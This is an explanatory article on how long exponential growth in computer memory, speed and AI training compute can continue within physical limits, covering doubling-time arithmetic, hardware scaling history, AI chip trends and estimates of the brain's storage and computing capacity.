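# Exponential growth of memory and computing power in a finite universe: why it matters now and how long it can last

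## What doubling, memory and computing power mean

Computer memory and speed have grown exponentially for decades. Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, put the pace at one doubling every two years over the second half of the twentieth century. He described this trend, usually called Moore's law, as "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". It cannot go on for ever, because every stored bit occupies some matter, every operation ties up some energy for some time, and only a finite amount of each is available.

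Exponential growth in a finite universe raises two questions: why does it matter to people who live long before it has to end, and when does it have to end? The same short calculation applies to both, but it requires a clear idea of what is growing.

### Memory, speed and energy

Memory is measured in bits. In *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, the founding paper of information theory, Shannon (1948) explained that a device with two stable positions, such as a relay, can store one bit. Two relays have four joint positions, three have eight, and N relays have 2^N, so N relays store N bits. A machine's memory is the number of bits it can hold at once. Manufacturers quote it in bytes, groups of eight bits. The H100, an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022 and now a common yardstick, holds 80 gigabytes, or about 640 billion bits.

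Speed is the number of operations per second. In AI, people count floating-point operations, or FLOPs. A FLOP is a single arithmetic step on numbers in a computer's version of scientific notation, where 602 × 10^21 stands in for a 24-digit integer. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines it broadly, as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers".

FLOP measures a total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures how many are done per second. Training compute, the number of operations used to train an AI model, is therefore given in FLOP. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026). An H100 chip has a peak speed of about 990 trillion FLOP/s. If H100s could sustain that speed, one would take about ten years to train GPT-3,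 and a thousand would take less than four days.

A chip's peak speed depends on how many bits each number takes up. NVIDIA's H100 data sheet lists 34 trillion FLOP/s for ordinary arithmetic on 64-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion for a 16-bit format. The 16-bit figure is twice the one above because vendors usually advertise speeds for calculations in which half the numbers are zeros that the chip can skip.

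The power a chip needs to run at a given speed depends on how much energy each operation uses. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or 700 joules per second. Dividing that by its 990 trillion operations per second gives about 0.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation.

Nobody can assume that these resources grow together. Here are four of Nvidia's AI chips in order of release, with speeds for 16-bit numbers, from Patel and Singh:

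| Chip | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak speed | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 80 GB | 2.0 TB/s | 312 trillion FLOP/s | 400 W |
| H100 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | ~990 trillion FLOP/s | 700 W |
| H200 | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | ~990 trillion FLOP/s | 700 W |
| B200 | 192 GB | 8 TB/s | ~2,250 trillion FLOP/s | 1,000 W |

Speed tripled from the A100 to the H100, but memory stayed the same. The H200 then had three quarters more memory than the H100 at the same speed. Across all four chips, speed rose sevenfold and power draw rose two and a half times, so the energy per operation fell to about a third.

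Memory bandwidth, in the middle of the table, is the rate at which data can move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic circuits. It often matters more than peak speed. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. When a language model writes text for a single user, it fetches nearly all of its stored numbers for every word or piece of a word, and does one multiplication and one addition with each number. At two bytes per number, that is about one operation per byte, so the arithmetic circuits sit idle more than 99% of the time. More bandwidth would make the text appear faster, but doubling the speed of the circuits would not. This is why it was worth making the H200, which has more bandwidth than the H100 but the same peak speed.

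Moving data also uses energy. Patel and Singh give 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for fetching 64 bits from a separate memory chip, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic step. Those figures come from an older generation of chips, so the ratio is a better guide than the absolute numbers.

Chips' computing speed has long been growing faster than their memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while their bandwidth rose 17-fold. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) reports that over twenty years, peak speed rose 60,000-fold and memory bandwidth 100-fold. This is partly because memory cells, arithmetic circuits and the connections between them present different manufacturing problems, so progress on one does not automatically carry over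 to the others. A claim that computing power doubled is therefore incomplete without stating which resource doubled, and whether per chip, per watt, per dollar or worldwide.

### Exponential growth and its doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by a fixed percentage in each unit of time. Its doubling time is how long it takes to become twice as large. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Bartlett, 1978) gives a rule of thumb for estimating the doubling time by dividing 70 by the percentage. At 5% a year, a quantity doubles in about 14 years, quadruples in 28 and is eight times as large after 42.

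The rule comes from a one-line equation. If A is the quantity and k its growth rate, then

dA/dt = kA

which means that the increase at any moment is proportional to what is already there. The solution is A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. Bartlett also writes the same curve in powers of two, as A₀ × 2^(t/T), with the doubling time T equal to ln 2 ÷ k. Since ln 2 is about 0.69, or 69%, dividing 70 by the percentage comes close enough.

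An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. Ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024, or roughly a thousand, and twenty multiply it by about a million.

No real quantity keeps one doubling time forever. A growth regime is a period in which the percentage rate stays roughly constant. One such regime has ended for DRAM, the ordinary memory in computers. Ma and Patterson note that the capacity of a single DRAM chip used to quadruple every three to six years, a doubling time of one and a half to three years. The next quadrupling, counted from the 8-gigabit chips of 2014, will take more than ten years, so DRAM capacity is now in a slower regime, with a doubling time above five years. Flash memory, the kind in phones and storage drives, has kept doubling every three years.

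### The time left before a limit

Suppose a resource stands at level A today, doubles every T years, and cannot exceed a limit L. After t years of steady growth it stands at A × 2^(t/T). Setting this equal to L and taking the logarithm to base 2 of both sides gives t/T = log₂(L/A), or in words:

time left = doubling time × log₂(limit ÷ present level)

The time left depends on the logarithm of the distance to the limit, so exponential growth can reach even a very distant limit surprisingly soon. If the limit is ten billion times the present level, reaching it takes about 33 doublings, because log₂ of ten billion is about 33. At two years per doubling, that is about 66 years. The table gives the time left, in years, for other distances and doubling times.

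| Limit ÷ present level | Doublings left | Doubling every year | Every 2 years | Every 5 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^3 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| 10^6 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 100 |
| 10^10 | 33 | 33 | 66 | 166 |
| 10^20 | 66 | 66 | 133 | 332 |
| 10^40 | 133 | 133 | 266 | 664 |

A mistake about a distant limit changes the time left much less than a mistake about the growth rate. Halving the growth rate doubles the time left in every row. If the true limit is a thousand times higher than estimated, that adds only ten doublings, whatever the starting point. With 133 doublings to go, this lengthens the time left by less than 8%. But if the estimated limit is only a thousand times above the current level, the same error doubles the time left, so nearby limits should be estimated with some care.

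In Bartlett's well-known illustration, one bacterium sits in a bottle at 11:00 and the colony doubles every minute, filling the bottle at noon. At 11:55 the colony takes up only 3% of the space, so the coming shortage might go unnoticed. At 11:59 the bottle is half full. If three more empty bottles then become available, the total space is four times the original. Log₂ of 4 is 2, so the extra bottles allow two more minutes of growth.

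The same formula can be applied to the physical limit on computing speed. Lloyd calculated the greatest speed that physics allows for a computer made from one kilogram of matter and found it about forty orders of magnitude above the computers of the time. Closing that gap would take 133 doublings, or 266 years at two years each, which Lloyd rounds to 250. That would still be less time than has passed since the early steam engine, but Lloyd considers it highly unlikely that the trend will last that long.

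The same derivation works if L is a threshold, such as the amount of computing a task needs, rather than a limit. If a task needs a million times more computing power than today's machines provide, steady doubling every two years gets there in about 40 years. If the ceiling is ten billion times above today's level, growth passes the threshold with about 13 doublings to spare, and it makes no difference to the task that growth must stop later. This is the basic reason temporary growth can matter. The objection that resources are finite has force only if the ceiling is below the threshold, or if steady doubling ends before the threshold is reached.

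The formula's weak point is that it assumes a constant doubling time. It underestimates the time left if doubling slows, as it did for DRAM, and overestimates it if doubling speeds up.

### What growth looks like as a ceiling approaches

Steady doubling right up to a limit, followed by a dead stop, is also a poor picture of how most growth ends. The simplest equation for a gradual end is the logistic equation:

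dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

Here K is the ceiling, and the equation is the exponential one multiplied by the fraction of K that is still unused. Multiplied out, it reads kA − kA²/K. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) explains this form as exponential growth minus a damping term that starts out tiny and eventually dominates. The result is an S-shaped curve that levels off at K.

At 1% of the ceiling, the extra factor is 0.99. A quantity that would grow by 10% a year with unlimited room grows by 9.9% instead, and few statistics on computing are accurate enough to show the difference. The accumulated effect is also small. If a resource with a two-year doubling time grows from 0.01% of its ceiling to 1%, this hundredfold rise takes a little over 13 years under pure exponential growth and about ten days longer under logistic growth.

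After that, the growth rate falls quickly. It is down to nine tenths of its original value at 10% of the ceiling, a half at 50%, and a tenth at 90%. Growing from 1% of the ceiling to 50% takes fewer than seven doubling times. The absolute increase per year is largest at that halfway point and shrinks every year afterwards.

If a resource starts far below its ceiling K and follows the logistic curve, the time-left formula gives almost exactly the date when it reaches half of K. By then its percentage growth rate has fallen by half, but it is still growing.

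A long, smooth record of doubling fits a ceiling a hundred times above the present about as well as a ceiling 10^20 times above it, so forecasters cannot tell how much growth is left by extending past data. They have to estimate it from what factories can produce, what power grids can supply and what physics permits. Growth is also not guaranteed to follow a logistic curve, and it can stop abruptly, for instance if the money runs out.

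A model that must eventually fail can still be a good one. Ord makes this point about models in which AI progress goes to infinity, which hardly anyone expects to happen. If the real ceiling is many orders of magnitude up, such a model may hold only briefly and still correctly describe an enormous range of abilities. The same is true of exponentials in computing, so the useful thing to know about one is the range over which it holds.

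### What "bounded universe" means

Whether or not the universe is infinite, computing can use only the part within reach. That part is bounded if it offers only finite matter for storing bits, finite energy for running operations and finite time to run them. Ord notes that the solar system has one of the galaxy's roughly 200 billion stars. By the time-left formula, growing from one star's resources to the whole galaxy's takes only 37 or 38 doublings, or about 75 years at one doubling every two years. But even light takes many thousands of years to cross the galaxy.

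Ord describes growth beyond the solar system as "slow and cubic". A civilisation that spreads outwards at a constant speed, which cannot exceed that of light, fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of the elapsed time. The volume doubles each time the elapsed time increases by 26%, so after a thousand years of expansion the next doubling takes 260 years, and after a million years it takes 260,000. The doubling time would keep growing even if there were endless stars to reach, and the accelerating expansion of the universe puts most stars out of reach.

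## How fast memory and computing power have grown

Between 1957 and 2018 the price of a gigabyte of computer memory fell by about 36% a year. At that rate it halves every year and a half and drops tenfold every five years. Bergal (2020) calculated this rate for AI Impacts, a research group, from prices that the computer scientist John McCallum had collected. The trend continued through at least one complete change of technology. The older entries in Stanford's *Memory Prices*, which continues McCallum's series, include magnetic-core memory, although people usually call these DRAM prices and DRAM dates only from 1968.

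### Memory and storage

The long average covers some very different periods. *Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm, 2021) gives the yearly change in DRAM prices for each period. The rows up to 1999 use average worldwide sales prices, and the later rows use the Bank of Korea's export price index.

| Period | Change in DRAM price per year | Time to halve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1974–1980 | −46% | 1.1 years |
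| 1980–1985 | −43% | 1.2 years |
| 1985–1990 | −25% | 2.4 years |
| 1990–1995 | −17% | 3.6 years |
| 1995–1999 | −46% | 1.1 years |
| 1999–2005 | −29% | 2.0 years |
| 2005–2011 | −38% | 1.5 years |
| 2011–2016 | +2% | none |

Flamm attributes the slow decade from 1985 to 1995 to trade disputes between Asian memory makers and the United States and Europe. The halt after 2011 had more to do with technology. By then Micron, the main American producer, was regularly telling investors that DRAM had run into scaling limits. McCallum's retail prices show a milder slowdown that started at about the same time. Bergal found that they fell by 15% a year from 2010, a rate at which a tenfold drop would take 14 years. The two series differ on whether prices fell slowly or stopped falling, but in both, the earlier rate of decline had ended by about 2011. A shortage has since pushed prices up, by more than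 400% from the start of 2024 according to a J.P. Morgan estimate that TechSpot reported.

The price decline slowed less for flash memory, whose export price fell by 27% a year from 2005 to 2011 and by 13% a year over the next five years. Manufacturers had found another way to add bits, which was to stack memory cells in layers, a design called 3D NAND. When cells lie flat on a chip, fitting more bits on it requires smaller cells, and below a certain size further shrinking is no longer worthwhile. Micron stopped shrinking its flat cells at 16 nanometres and moved to 3D NAND, which it could build with equipment it already had.

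Hard disks had the longest period of steady growth. According to StorageNewsletter, the number of bits per square inch of disk grew by an average of 41% a year from 1956 to 2014, doubling every two years and increasing by a factor of about 450 million overall. By 2014 drives held one terabit per square inch, and laboratory work suggested that up to ten might be possible. At the old rate, drives would have reached ten terabits by about 2021, but *Future of Tape* (Lantz, 2024) describes disk scaling as having "stagnated". Lantz works for IBM, which sells tape drives that compete with disks, but retail prices support the point. A gigabyte of disk space cost roughly ten dollars in 2000, less than ten cents in 2010 and still about two cents in 2020.

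World storage capacity grew more slowly than any of these technologies did at its fastest. In *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, Hilbert and López (2012) measured the capacity of everything that holds information, including paper, film and vinyl records, in compressed bytes. The total grew 25% a year, doubling every three years, from 2.6 exabytes (billion gigabytes) in 1986 to 309 exabytes in 2007. Digital storage grew much faster, from hardly any of the total in 1986 to 94% in 2007.

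### Moore's law

In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every year. Ten years later he changed this to every two years. Another popular figure, 18 months, matched the growth of DRAM chips, which held four times as many bits every three years. "Moore's law" can therefore refer to any of three doubling times. Over 20 years, doubling every year gives about a thousand times more growth than doubling every two years.

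The industry kept the doubling going through a series of technology nodes, or generations of manufacturing equipment. Each node made the smallest feature a factory could print about 30% narrower. Since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49, a transistor then took up about half the area, and about twice as many fitted on the same piece of silicon. According to Flamm, new nodes came every three years until the mid-1990s, then every two years until 2014. Intel then needed about five years to reach its next node. The industry slowed less than Intel did, since the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC brought out new nodes in 2018, 2020 and 2022.

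Density matters economically because it affects the cost of each transistor. For decades, processing a square centimetre of silicon cost nearly the same from one node to the next, because factories kept moving to larger wafers, the discs from which they cut chips. Halving a transistor's area therefore halved its cost, so transistors became about 21% cheaper each year with three-year nodes and almost 30% cheaper with two-year nodes. The last move to larger wafers came around 2002. According to Intel's figures, the area of a transistor shrank to a twenty-fifth between 2002 and 2014, but the cost of processing each unit of area rose two and a half times, so a transistor's cost fell only to about a ninth. From 2012 on, several companies that buy their chips from contract factories complained that transistors had stopped getting cheaper. Two of them, Nvidia and AMD, skipped a node and stayed with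 the same one for five years.

### Dennard scaling and the end of faster clocks

Until about 2004 smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. A processor works in steps set by a clock, and the power that its switching circuits use is proportional to

C × V² × f

where C is the capacitance (how much charge a transistor needs per volt), V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency, the number of steps per second. Robert Dennard, who had invented DRAM at IBM, worked out with colleagues in 1974 what happens if engineers shrink every dimension and the voltage together. At 0.7 times the size, capacitance falls to 0.7 and V² to about 0.5. The transistor also switches in 0.7 of the time, so the clock can run 1.4 times as fast. Multiplied together, these factors cut the power per transistor in half. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so the chip does far more work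 and gets no hotter.

This recipe, called Dennard scaling, depends on a falling voltage. The supply voltage has to stay safely above the threshold at which a transistor turns on, and a lower threshold lets more current leak through transistors that are supposed to be off. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) explains that the insulating layer inside each transistor had also shrunk to a few atoms thick. Voltages stopped falling at around one volt. The table shows what one more node does to a chip with and without the drop in voltage.

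| Factor per node | Dennard scaling | Fixed voltage, faster clock | Fixed voltage, same clock |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per area | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Capacitance | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Voltage | 0.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Clock frequency | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1 |
| Power per transistor | 0.5 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Power per area | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |

If voltage stays fixed while clock speed rises, the heat from each square centimetre of a chip doubles with each manufacturing generation. In 2004 Intel cancelled a 4-gigahertz processor because it would have needed awkward cooling, and clock speeds have risen little since. Even at a constant clock speed, heat per square centimetre rises by 40% with each generation. Researchers therefore projected that by 2018 designers might have to keep half of a chip switched off at any moment, a problem they called dark silicon.

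The effect on ordinary computers was large. Flamm measured the speed of Intel's desktop processors on a standard set of test programs. Their speed on whole-number calculations grew by 58% a year from 1995 to 2000, 33% a year from 2000 to 2004 and 17% a year from 2005 to 2016, so the doubling time rose from 18 months to more than four years. Price declines slowed too. The official US price index for microprocessors fell by about 50% a year in the late 1990s and by 3% a year from 2011 to 2015. Economists disagree about the 3% figure. One study found that Intel's prices, adjusted for quality, kept falling as fast as ever, which Flamm attributes to variables missing from the study's statistical model.

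### Parallel chips

Transistors were still getting smaller, so manufacturers used them to put several processors, or cores, on one chip. This only helps with work that programmers can divide. If a fraction s of a program has to run in sequence, N cores speed it up by a factor of

1 ÷ (s + (1 − s)/N)

a result known as Amdahl's law. With s at 5%, 16 cores make the program about nine times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than twenty times as fast.

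Some work splits easily into parts that can run at the same time. Drawing a picture means computing millions of points that hardly depend on one another, so graphics chips (GPUs) have many small cores. Specialised circuits also do more computation per joule, and Markov mentions a 500-fold gain in efficiency for video decoding. According to Hilbert and López, the combined speed of the world's general-purpose computers, which include PCs, servers and phones, grew 61% a year between 1986 and 2007, while that of graphics chips, signal processors and the small controllers inside appliances grew 86% a year. The general-purpose share of all computing capacity fell from 41% to 3%, and much of the rest was in graphics cards. Training a neural network also consists mostly of multiplications that can run side by side, so AI researchers could use a kind of chip whose progress had hardly slowed when clock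 speeds stalled.

Gains in energy efficiency have slowed too. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, found with colleagues that the number of operations per joule doubled about every 1.6 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend that became known as Koomey's law. He later put the doubling time since 2000 at a little over two and a half years. The pace for AI hardware is similar. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Sanders and colleagues studied 500 systems built between 2019 and 2025 and found that performance doubled every nine months and power needs every year. These rates imply that operations per joule doubled every three years. At that pace, efficiency grows tenfold in a decade, compared with about 75-fold under the original Koomey's law.

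Computing had changed technologies before the switch from faster clocks to more cores. Frank (2002), in *Physical Limits of Computing*, traced its growth back through transistors, vacuum tubes and electromechanical relays to gears, and found one exponential curve across all of them, which if anything bent upwards. That long curve is a chain of shorter periods of growth, each of which ran into a different obstacle. A successor has usually arrived in time, but this is not guaranteed to continue, and nothing has yet restored the old rate of improvement in disks and DRAM prices.

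### The growth of AI computing

Before about 2010, the training compute of notable AI systems doubled roughly every 21 months, according to figures that Human Progress quotes. That was close to the pace at which hardware was improving, so developers cannot have been increasing their budgets very much. Since then, training compute has doubled about every six months. The current figures below come mostly from *Trends in AI*, a set of estimates that the research institute Epoch AI last updated in November 2026.

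| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute of frontier language models | since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | Epoch AI |
| Total AI chip capacity | since 2022 | 3.3× | 7 months | Epoch AI |
| AI chip capacity sold per quarter | since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | Epoch AI |
| Performance of AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 9 months | Pilz and colleagues |
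| AI chip performance per dollar | since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | Epoch AI |

The first figure has a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year, and comparing two models gives a rough check on it. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 1,600 times as much as GPT-3 took five years earlier, or growth of a little over four times a year. There has been less evidence since then, because the leading companies publish little about how they train their models.

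Epoch AI measures total computing capacity in H100-equivalents. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

Total capacity has grown by 3.3 times a year, although sales now grow by only 2.5 times a year. Capacity grew faster because sales jumped about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, when the existing total was still small. If sales keep growing by 2.5 times a year, growth in total capacity will gradually slow to the same rate. It had already slowed to about threefold in 2025. The lower rate is therefore the better starting point for projecting total capacity.

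Epoch AI's sales data indicate that recent growth in AI computing power came more from higher spending on chips than from better chips. Buyers spent about $3.8 billion on AI chips in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a 16-fold increase in 2025 dollars. Over the same period, performance per dollar rose 2.5 times. Together these made the computing power sold per quarter grow about 40-fold. That is 5.3 doublings, of which four came from higher spending and 1.3 from better performance per dollar.

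Growth in training compute splits in much the same way. Compute grows by a factor of 5 a year while its cost grows by a factor of 3.5, so better value for money accounts for a factor of only about 1.4. The rest comes from using more chips and running them for longer, and developers cannot keep lengthening training runs. By either calculation, higher spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth, measured in doublings.

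The estimate for chips is also the less certain one. Performance per dollar barely changed from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled within a year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market. The 49% average has a confidence interval of 36% to 66% and is based on the chips' theoretical peak speeds. Pilz and colleagues' figures, in which hardware costs double every year, imply that performance per dollar grew only about 26% a year for whole supercomputers. By either estimate, AI hardware has improved at a rate that would have looked ordinary or even slow in the 1990s, while spending on it has grown extraordinarily fast.

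### The memory wall

All of these figures count arithmetic. Memory has increasingly lagged behind, a problem engineers call the memory wall. Over the twenty years that *AI and Memory Wall* covers, arithmetic speed doubled about every 15 months and memory bandwidth every three years, so the ratio between them doubled about every two years. A program limited by arithmetic at the start of that period could easily be limited by memory bandwidth by the end, even if the program hadn't changed.

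Memory capacity has grown even more slowly than bandwidth. Nvidia launched the A100 chip in 2020 and began to ship the B200 in late 2024. Over those four and a half years, peak speed doubled about every 1.6 years, bandwidth every 2.3 and memory capacity every 3.6. For every trillion operations per second, the A100 had 256 megabytes of memory and the B200 has 85. Developers have to spread a large model over many chips partly because it doesn't fit on one, and the links between the chips then become another bottleneck.

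Chip designers have again responded mainly by building upwards. High-bandwidth memory, the type used in all of these AI chips, consists of stacked DRAM chips placed right beside the processor, with thousands of short connections instead of a few long ones. This raises bandwidth and saves energy, but every bit still needs its own DRAM cell, so stacking does little to make the price per bit fall as it once did.

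In the most recent data, however, useful capacity has by one measure grown faster than raw computing capacity. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports an index of how much work the world's AI chips can do for agents, which are AI systems that carry out long, multi-step tasks. The index, which takes account of memory and the links between chips, rose 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. Buyers have evidently been paying for memory and connections. One year is too short to show that the wall is coming down, but growth in FLOP/s can understate growth in useful capacity as well as overstate it.

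### Why early data cannot reveal the ceiling

The solution of the logistic equation shows why nobody can fit an S-shaped curve to one of these records and read off the ceiling K. If E(t) is the pure exponential that the quantity would follow with unlimited room, then

A(t) = E(t) ÷ (1 + E(t)/K)

On a logarithmic scale, the exponential E is a straight line, and the ceiling K puts the growth curve ln(1 + E/K) below that line. K appears only in this term. While A is much smaller than K, the term is almost equal to A/K, so when A is 1% of the ceiling, the data are only about 1% below the exponential. An analyst has to detect a gap that small to learn anything about K.

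Suppose a quantity doubles every year while it is far below its ceiling, and an analyst has ten yearly measurements, each with an error of about 10%. By the last measurement, the quantity has reached a quarter of its ceiling. A pure exponential still fits well. The best-fitting one has a doubling time of 1.04 years instead of 1, which accounts for most of the slowdown. It misses the last measurement by 11% and all the others by less than 6%, so the analyst could easily mistake the remaining slowdown for measurement error. If the quantity had reached only 1% of its ceiling by the last measurement, the exponential would miss that measurement by less than half a percent.

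By the same calculation, if the quantity had no ceiling, ten measurements would typically rule out, with 95% confidence, only ceilings below about four times the latest value. Older measurements add little, because nearly all the information about the ceiling K is in the last few points. Even an unlimited number of them would raise that bound to only about eight times the latest value. Physical limits may be dozens of orders of magnitude away, far above any ceiling these data could rule out.

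In real data, growth also speeds up and slows down for reasons unrelated to any ceiling. Epoch AI sees signs that growth in AI chip sales has slowed further since 2024, but says the slowdown is not statistically significant and may be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, reaches customers. Nobody can yet determine from the sales figures which explanation is right.

People have both overestimated and underestimated how fast computing would grow. The semiconductor industry's official roadmap once forecast 10-gigahertz processors for the 45-nanometre node, but when that node arrived, processors ran at 3 to 4 gigahertz. A forecaster who fitted a logistic curve to DRAM prices in the early 1990s would have guessed too low. Growth in bits per dollar had dropped to about a third of its rate in the late 1970s. On a logistic curve, that means a quantity has reached about two thirds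 of its ceiling and will never double again. Over the next five years, bits per dollar rose about twentyfold.

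## When growing machines reach the scale of the brain

The human brain weighs about one and a half kilograms and runs on about 20 watts. Whatever computing it does, physics evidently permits that much computing in a small space and with very little power. The brain is also finite, so people can ask when machines will catch up with it. The argument that they would do so early in the twenty-first century has three premises:

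- A finite amount of memory and speed is enough for human-level ability.
- The memory and speed of machines grow exponentially.
- The growth lasts until machines have that amount.

If all three hold, machines will one day have enough hardware for human-level ability, and the time-left formula gives a date. The third premise is much weaker than a claim that growth goes on for ever. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) accepted that Moore's law must eventually fail and trusted it for only about 15 more years. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 did 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second, and he put the brain between 10^14 and 10^17. The lower figure was six doublings away and the higher one 16. He assumed a doubling time of 12 to 18 months, so 15 years was ample for the lower figure and, at the faster rate, nearly enough for the higher one.

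### How much memory the brain has

Turing (1950) quoted estimates of 10^10 to 10^15 bits for the brain's storage capacity and leaned towards the low end. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, could then hold about 165,000 bits. He thought 10^9 bits would be enough for the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* at 2 × 10^9 bits. These were informed guesses, and he gave no derivation.

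In 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer reached a similar number by measuring what people remember. *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes his method. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words, music and nonsense syllables, then took tests minutes to days later. The tests were often multiple-choice ones that could detect even a vague memory. Comparing the scores with those of people who had never seen the material corrected for lucky guesses. Landauer converted the difference into bits, divided by the time spent memorising, and got close to two bits per second for every kind of material. At 16 waking hours a day for 70 years, that comes to about three billion bits. Merkle gives the lifetime total as somewhat over 10^9 bits, accurate to within a factor of ten. The estimate excludes skills such as riding a bicycle.

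Counting synapses, the connections between neurons, gives far higher figures. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated how many bits one synapse can store. They used electron microscopy to reconstruct a tiny block of a rat's hippocampus, a brain region involved in forming memories. When the same incoming fibre makes two synapses on the same branch of a neuron, both have had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size is noise. In 17 such pairs, size typically varied by about 8%, while sizes across all synapses ranged over a factor of 60. About 26 distinguishable sizes fit into that range. Since a synapse's size goes with its strength, it can store about log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

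| Estimate | Bits | Bytes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turing, for the imitation game | 10^9 | 125 MB |
| Landauer, remembered over a lifetime | a few × 10^9 | a few hundred MB |
| One H100 chip, for comparison | 6.4 × 10^11 | 80 GB |
| 100 trillion synapses at 4.7 bits | 4.7 × 10^14 | 59 TB |
| 100 trillion synapses at one byte | 8 × 10^14 | 100 TB |

The synapse count is more than 100,000 times Landauer's figure, mainly because Landauer measured what people could show that they had learned, while a synapse count measures the capacity of the hardware. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* draws a related distinction between the states that an ideal observer could read off a synapse and the information that a network of neurons can store and safely retrieve. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* argues for an intermediate figure of at most about 100 billion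 bits of learned information, which would fit on one H100 several times over. Copying a brain synapse by synapse would require the capacity given by the synapse count, but a machine that only has to match what people can do might manage with Landauer's figure, although nobody knows how to organise such a memory.

### How much speed the brain needs

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Moravec (1998) estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, because engineers had already written programs that do part of the retina's job. The retina sends the brain about a million signals about edges and motion, ten times per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or motion, so matching the retina takes 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the whole brain would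 take about 10^14 instructions per second.

Moravec checked this estimate against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. When playing chess, Deep Blue did the equivalent of about 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brainpower to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. He had no independent evidence for that fraction, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

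Bostrom got his upper figure by counting signals. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second through each synapse and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17.

*New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020) summarizes the most thorough study, which was done for the grant maker Open Philanthropy and drew on more than 30 experts. Carlsmith also counted signals, but he assumed far lower firing rates, between one signal every ten seconds and one per second. Across 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, that makes 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. A simple model of what one signal does to the next neuron takes about one FLOP, and Carlsmith allowed up to 100 in case that model leaves something out. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. He expects this to cover learning too, though he is less sure of that.

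Other methods give a wider spread:

| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
| --- | --- |
| Edge and motion detection in the retina, scaled up | 10^14 |
| Signals through synapses, low firing rates | 10^13 to 10^17 |
| Image-recognition software compared with the visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Communication inside the brain compared with supercomputers | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |
| Neural networks that predict the retina's output, scaled up | 10^16 to 10^20 |
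| Detailed electrical simulation of every neuron | 2 × 10^19 |
| A separate deep neural network for every neuron | 10^21 |

The brain's energy use gives a rough upper limit on the computing power needed to match it. Erasing a bit releases a minimum amount of heat, called the Landauer limit. A computer that ran on 20 watts, about what the brain uses, and erased one bit per FLOP could do at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. This is not a strict bound, because the brain may not do anything that resembles a FLOP, but Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more. He considers it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, given the right software, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%.

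Even a perfect estimate of this kind would show only what is sufficient. Carlsmith compares it to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough for such a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer.

### What a 10,000-fold uncertainty does to the date

Carlsmith's range covers a factor of 10,000, but it can still be useful for forecasting because only 13.3 doublings (log₂ of 10,000) separate the bottom from the top. Machines would cross the range in about 27 years with a doubling time of two years, and in less than eight years with a doubling time of seven months.

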